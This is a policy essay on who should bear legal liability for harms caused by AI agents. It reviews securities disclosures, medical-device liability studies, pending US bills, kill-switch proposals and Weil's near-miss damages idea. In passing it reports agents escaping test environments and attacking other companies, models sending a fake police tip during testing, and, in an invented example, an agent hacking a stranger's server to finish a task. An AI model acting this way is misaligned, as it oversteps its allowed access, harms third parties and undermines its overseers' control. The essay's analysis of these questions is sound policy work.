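The length of a risk section is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines are not expected to escape human control, wrote 50,400. Anthropic's section also covers business risks such as shortages of computing power and opposition to data centres.

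An investor who wants to know whether liability is changing an agent's design would learn more from money set aside for claims, or from a decision to delay a product, than from a warning in a securities filing. The warning does not show how likely the company thinks a loss is, how much it would cost or what the company has done to prevent it. Accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, so a recorded loss shows more about what the company expects.

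The warning proves that the company knew about the risk in general. Anthropic would find it hard to argue that an agent deleting data was unforeseeable, because its prospectus gave data deletion and financial transactions as examples of harm that may be difficult to reverse. California has used OpenAI's publications against it in a similar way. A general warning would be less useful to a plaintiff who had to prove that the company knew about a particular break-in.

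A company can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In In re Alphabet (2021), the Ninth Circuit let investors proceed with a suit alleging that Google's parent company had reported no important change in its risks after discovering a bug that exposed users' data. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed agents that escaped test environments and attacked other companies. A developer with that history risks a similar suit if it tells investors only that an agent might escape.

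Shareholders' suits could cost a developer far more than suits by the people its agents harm. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares after falsely claiming that a person can halt any of its agents within a minute. If the shares fall 5% when the truth comes out, the buyers lose $500 million, even if no agent has hurt anyone. As with California's claims against OpenAI, the company can avoid this liability by making the statement true or by promising less. Securities law also gives it a reason to disclose more about its agents' dangers. It can promise less and disclose more without changing the agents.

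### Whether liability has changed designs elsewhere

Medical devices offer better evidence than AI because they have a longer history of lawsuits and patents. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have published three studies that bear on whether legal exposure leads to safer technology or less technology.

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) compared medical device patents in American states before and after the states limited doctors' and hospitals' liability for malpractice. On average, inventors patented significantly fewer devices after the reforms, especially in fields where patients sue most often. A likely explanation is that doctors who worry about lawsuits buy devices that help them avoid mistakes. By the same reasoning, a deployer that fears paying for its agent's mistakes would look for an agent that asks before acting, even if nobody could sue the developer. The study's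 patent counts do not measure how many patients the inventions protected.

The study of radiation devices, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), comes closest to the question of design. In 2009 the public learned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the intended radiation dose during CT brain scans. Galasso and Luo compared patents and regulatory clearances for radiation diagnostic devices with those for other medical devices, before and after the news. They found that makers of radiation devices developed more risk-reducing technology and released more new products. In 2010 the manufacturers' trade association also published a standard for scanners that warn operators about a high dose and require them to confirm before exceeding a set limit, much as proposed confirmation steps for agents would.

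However, the radiation study measures a response to public alarm. Patients sued, but the study's design cannot separate the effect of their lawsuits from the effect of hospitals wanting safer machines. The study is therefore better evidence that frightened customers can change a product than that courts can. The fixes at Replit and Railway also followed publicity.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that liability risk reduced innovation in medical implants. Vitek, a small company, made jaw implants coated with Teflon, and many of them failed. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won most of the cases but spent far more on its defense than it had earned from the material. It and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of implants then fell by more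 than a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of such materials did not change significantly.

A model maker could be in DuPont's position if a start-up built a dangerous agent on its model and then went bankrupt. Model makers facing joint liability might stop supplying small companies. But DuPont earned very little from implants and could not control their design. A large AI developer has more to lose by withdrawing, because it earns much of its revenue from businesses that build on its models, and it can make the product safer by training those models to stop when told.

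A study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) suggests how both effects can be real. They compared manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more product research, and at the average level they raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high levels, the effect became negative. Developers whose agents mostly waste money or delete files, and whose contracts cap what they owe, are probably still near the low end, where more liability would be likelier to improve their products than to drive them out of the market.

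## Bills in the US Congress

When an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter, federal criminal law may hold nobody responsible. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Amazon used against Perplexity, requires intentional access. Neither the user who gave the agent a lawful task nor the company that built it intended a break-in. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have to find an employee who had that intent.

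Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them. "And yet no one could be liable under current law," he says (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

The warning fits criminal law better than civil law. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, agreed at a Senate hearing on September 30 that the need to prove intent could limit hacking prosecutions. But he said that state tort law was flexible enough to reach AI developers. A negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, though many people harmed by agents will struggle to prove carelessness or a loss that tort law compensates.

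### The administration's case for liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to rely on liability instead of new safety rules. He told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

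Bessent's argument has the merit that Shavell saw in liability, that companies know more about their own products than a regulator does. But it assumes that creators are liable. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that this is still unsettled, as is whether users share responsibility for what they instruct a model to do.

On October 9, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. That incident illustrates Weil's point, because a person who knowingly sends police a false report usually commits a crime, but apparently nobody at Anthropic meant to send one.

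The task force threatened unspecified consequences for companies that delay. At the hearing nine days earlier, Senator Ruben Gallego had complained that companies were not required to report rogue models. Companies that want the government's goodwill may still comply with a demand that has no clear legal basis, but such a demand gives victims no grounds to sue.

### Four proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to decide who is liable for harm caused by AI. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability to AI. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals with hacking. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act to help people harmed by someone else's agent. Senator Cynthia Lummis,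 a Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would instead protect some developers from lawsuits if they publish information about their models.

| Bill | Who pays | For what | Who benefits | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; sometimes the deployer | Careless design or warnings, broken promises about the product, defects | Individuals | No reasonable safer design; an unforeseeable risk |
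| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Hacking by an agent | The public, through prosecutors; probably victims too | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know that the agent could hack |
| CLAIM Act | Developer | Harm from its agent | Third parties | Reasonable care is no defence |
| RISE Act | Professionals who use AI, instead of its developer | Their own professional mistakes | Developers that disclose | Immunity for the developer, unless it was reckless or wilfully did wrong |

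None of these proposals is law. Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. Trahan released a discussion draft of her proposal for comment on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service.

Reports differ on whether senators have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Hawley's press release of October 1, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators "announced" it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they had introduced it, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes plans to do so. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have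 to start again in the next Congress.

### An agent that hacks a stranger's server

In this invented example, Nadia, a licensed accountant, asks an agent to collect a client's receipts for a tax return. One supplier's website rejects the login, so the agent exploits a security flaw in the server that hosts the site and copies the receipts, corrupting other files in the process. The server belongs to Tom, who runs a small hosting business in his own name and has never dealt with Nadia or the agent's developer. Repairs and lost customers cost him $60,000.

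The developer's own tests had shown that the model could hack. The developer had trained it not to, but had not installed a filter to stop it from attacking somebody else's server.

**The AI LEAD Act** would let Tom sue the developer in federal court. The bill treats every AI system as a product and counts financial injury as harm, so the rule against recovering pure economic loss would be much less of an obstacle. It also defines a product's design to include the choice of training data, the testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer could not argue that the hack was not part of the design.

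Tom could claim that the developer designed the agent carelessly. He would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the agent was not reasonably safe without it. Adding the missing filter is a good candidate for that alternative, and given its own tests, the developer would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable.

Tom could also bring a strict liability claim, but the bill is unclear about how much this would differ from a negligence claim. It requires proof of an alternative design in actions over an "unreasonably dangerous" product, a phrase it uses for strict liability, but then refers to the paragraph on careless design. If a court required an alternative design for both claims, strict liability would add little to negligence. Otherwise, Tom might win just by showing that an agent that hacks servers to fetch receipts is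 unreasonably dangerous.

Nadia would probably drop out of the case. The bill directs courts to dismiss a deployer that neither substantially modified the product nor deliberately misused it, as long as the developer is in court and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, however, Tom could collect from Nadia everything the developer would have owed, although she did nothing wrong. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* grants that supporters of liability reasonably ask whether users with little technical expertise should bear all these risks. The AI LEAD Act would make Nadia, who is one of those users, bear them in this situation. It would also give businesses a reason to buy agents from developers that will still be solvent in a few years.

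If Tom had incorporated his business, a court might hold that the company could not sue under the bill. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority (2012), the US Supreme Court read "individual" in another law to mean a human being. Hugging Face might be unable to sue for the same reason.

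The ban on contract terms that "unreasonably" limit liability could help companies more. It also covers claims under state law, so a business like PocketOS might use it to overturn a liability cap of six months' fees, even if it could not bring a federal claim.

**The AI Agent Accountability Act** would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to set up reasonable safeguards against hacking. The knowledge requirement would rarely protect leading developers, because they test their models for hacking ability. In Tom's case, the dispute would be over whether the filter was a reasonable safeguard.

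Roll Call reports that Hawley has described the standard as "reckless" design. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. The difference matters most for the criminal penalties, because Murphy has said that executives could go to prison, and American law seldom imprisons people for ordinary carelessness.

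Nadia asked for receipts, so she should not be liable under either standard. As 葉 describes the bill, an operator is liable only if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause hacking damage.

The Justice Department and state attorneys general could bring cases, but it is less certain that Tom could. The CFAA lets victims sue hackers but bars such suits over the negligent design of software, which is close to what Tom would be alleging. The bill would need to change that provision to give him a claim. At the hearing, Ohm recommended giving people an explicit right to sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by agents, according to LaCasse.

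**The CLAIM Act** would be Tom's best option. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Tom would still have to prove that the agent caused his loss, and the developer might dispute the $60,000. But nobody would need to decide whether a careful developer would have installed the filter. Ohm's own proposal for strict liability would not help Tom, because it would cover only serious physical injury and death.

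**The RISE Act** would give a developer immunity from civil claims over errors its AI makes when a licensed professional uses it to serve a client. In exchange, the developer would have to publish technical documentation about the model and explain its known weaknesses to professionals. The bill could leave people who would otherwise sue the developer worse off than they are now. NBC News quotes Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, as saying that professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make".

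That reasoning suits an accountant who copies a wrong tax rate from a chatbot, because she has the training to check it, but not Tom, who is nobody's client. He could also argue that breaking into a server is not the kind of error the bill is meant to cover. If a court disagreed, he could sue only Nadia unless the developer had been reckless, and he would probably recover nothing from her because she was not careless. The immunity would not apply if Nadia were a shopkeeper doing her own accounts.

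### What each bill would lead a developer to build

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's agents commit 100 break-ins like this one every year, causing $6 million in losses. A filter would cost the developer $1 million a year and stop 60 of them. Further training would cost another $1.5 million a year and stop 30 of the remaining 40, preventing another $1.8 million in losses. Society would gain from both measures because each would prevent more harm than it costs.

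Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer that installed the filter might persuade a court that its safeguards were reasonable. It would then owe nothing for the other 40 break-ins and would have no legal reason to pay for the training. In principle, a court should require the training too, since it prevents more harm than it costs, but missing training is harder to notice than a missing filter. A careless-design claim under the AI LEAD Act has the same weakness.

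Under the CLAIM Act, the developer would owe $2.4 million a year for the remaining break-ins if every victim sued and collected. The training would cost the developer $1.5 million and save it $1.8 million, so it would pay for both safeguards. But if fewer than five in six victims collected, the training would cost more than it saved. Hosting businesses do not always find out who attacked them, so strict liability alone might not be enough to make the developer pay for the training.

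The RISE Act would encourage developers to publish known failures, which would help a deployer decide what to keep an agent away from. But for the uses the Act covers, a developer that had published a weakness would not reduce its liability by fixing it.

The AI LEAD Act's timing rules also affect these incentives. Courts would judge a design defect as of the time the developer sold or distributed the product. This works better for products that don't change after sale than for an agent that its developer updates every month, and it could leave out an agent that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says this raises concerns about due process. Covering earlier harm would compensate more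 victims, but it could not change how developers designed the agents that caused it.

### Harms too large for any company to pay

All of these bills make somebody pay after the harm, which fails if the damages far exceed anyone's assets. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to hold companies responsible for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks: strict liability, punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance. He has developed these proposals since 2024.

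Weil would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as courts do to blasting with explosives, because even careful developers cannot yet make these systems reliably safe.

The proposal for near misses is more unusual. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory and does $5 million of damage at another company. Investigators conclude that the flaw that let it escape had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm was $100 million. But the developer has only $50 billion in assets, so its expected payment for the disaster was $5 million. The threat of liability therefore left out the other $95 million of expected harm.

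If the disaster happened, no court could collect the difference. Weil would collect it earlier, by adding $95 million in punitive damages to the award for the escape that did happen. Before the escape, a $40 million precaution would have saved the developer only $10 million in expected payments under ordinary liability, but $105 million under Weil's rule. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier makes up for injurers who avoid being sued, while Weil's punitive damages make up for injurers who could never pay for the disaster, by charging them while they still have money.

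It works best when the same precautions prevent small accidents and disasters. Better laboratory containment probably prevents both. But a developer could block only the kind of attack that led to the first award and leave the larger danger in place, and a court would have to distinguish that from a fix that reduces the larger danger too.

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that small developers can pay these awards. A company that no insurer would cover could not operate, so insurers would in effect decide who may build advanced agents.

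### Objections to Weil's proposals

Nobody knows that the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000. If one expert puts it at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000, the punitive award could be anything from $950,000 to $950 million. A regulator deciding whether to allow a test faces the same uncertainty but does not have to convert its estimate into a dollar amount. Under Weil's approach, the court at least acts only after an incident, which gives it some evidence about how the system fails. Errors would matter less if they averaged out over many cases, but near misses of this kind may be rare, and jurors who have just heard about the end of civilisation may not err equally in both directions.

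The Constitution is a greater obstacle. The $95 million award is 19 times the compensation, well above the ratios that the Supreme Court normally accepts. The Court did uphold $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation in TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But in Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), it held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not in the case, and explained that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. In a near miss, nearly all of the potential victims are not parties to the lawsuit.

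Congress might avoid part of this problem by creating a civil penalty that the developer pays to the government. Courts would then apply the constitutional ban on excessive fines, asking whether the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence. The outcome would be uncertain, but if the law included a schedule of penalties, developers would at least know what to expect, which they don't when a jury decides the award.

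Near-miss damages would also give developers more reason to hide incidents, so the proposal needs a duty to report them, with heavy penalties for concealment. The Super Intelligence Force's demand is a weak substitute for such a duty.

Insurers have already told AI developers that their capacity is limited. Nuclear power is an example of both the benefits and the limits of compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear plant must hold private insurance, now about $500 million for each site, and all operators must contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, which is also the legal cap on the industry's liability. The scheme pays for accidents that would bankrupt a single operator, but operators have no financial reason to prevent harm to the public beyond the cap, which is the problem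 Weil wants to solve.

### Small and open-weight developers

A fixed insurance requirement would burden small companies most. A $2 million premium is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could put a start-up out of business. That may be the right result if the start-up's agents are just as dangerous, since victims subsidize a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. But it would be wrong if the requirement were based on the size of the model and ignored what the agent could access.

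Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer or add a safeguard to it later. Users can also remove the safeguards it came with. The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Developers anticipate that some users will remove safeguards, so the exception might seldom apply. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they argue strengthen defences and transparency. Even without a ban, strict liability might discourage developers from releasing such models.

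The AI LEAD Act would be hard to enforce against foreign developers. It would require them to appoint a representative in the United States before they offer a product there, but a developer that had only posted its model online might ignore the rule. An American business that built an agent on the model could then have to pay in the developer's place. This would push businesses to use American models, or to run foreign ones behind strict permission checks. In this respect the bill might give American developers an advantage over their Chinese competitors, although Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set American AI back.

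### Regulation before the harm

The strongest argument for direct regulation is that a regulator can act before a disaster, when no plaintiff yet exists. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed such a law, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to take emergency action.

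This would require developers to build in a way to interrupt their models however unlikely they thought a lawsuit was, whereas the liability bills only make it more expensive to leave that out. But the power to shut down a model does little good until someone notices a problem, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended measures aimed more directly at noticing problems. Independent researchers would evaluate models from inside the company during development, and developers would have to monitor their agents and preserve readable records of the agents' reasoning.

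Senate negotiators have also discussed a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could remove California's bar on blaming the AI, which would make developers less answerable to the people their agents harm even as the government gained more power over them.

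In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil responds to the case for regulation by arguing that liability suits AI. He accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but expects harm from AI to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and companies. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description, but a cancelled booking or a break-in by an unidentified agent does not. Harm from an open-weight model that thousands of people have altered fits it least.

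The two approaches can also support each other. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that broke a safety law would be treated as defective with respect to the risk that law addressed. If Congress passed both that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, someone harmed by an agent that nobody could shut down would not have to argue about alternative designs. A developer that complied with the law could still be liable, so it would still have a reason to do more than the law required.

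Neither approach has an easy path through Congress. Most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing stressed competition with China, and the administration has rejected new safeguards. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed a set of safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the country could not rely on voluntary commitments alone. Bessent could in principle support a liability bill, since he told Congress he wants a law that makes creators pay. So far, though, he and Sacks have defended existing liability laws.
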